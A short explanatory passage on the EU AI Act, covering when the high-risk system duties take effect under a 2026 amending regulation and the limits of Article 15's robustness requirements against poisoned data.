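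The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The regulation cites late technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected.

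Systems already on the market when the duty starts will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

Article 15 doesn't guarantee that its measures will keep out all poisoned data. It requires developers to respond to attacks as well as prevent them, and requires systems only to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which contains the corresponding provisions for general-purpose models.
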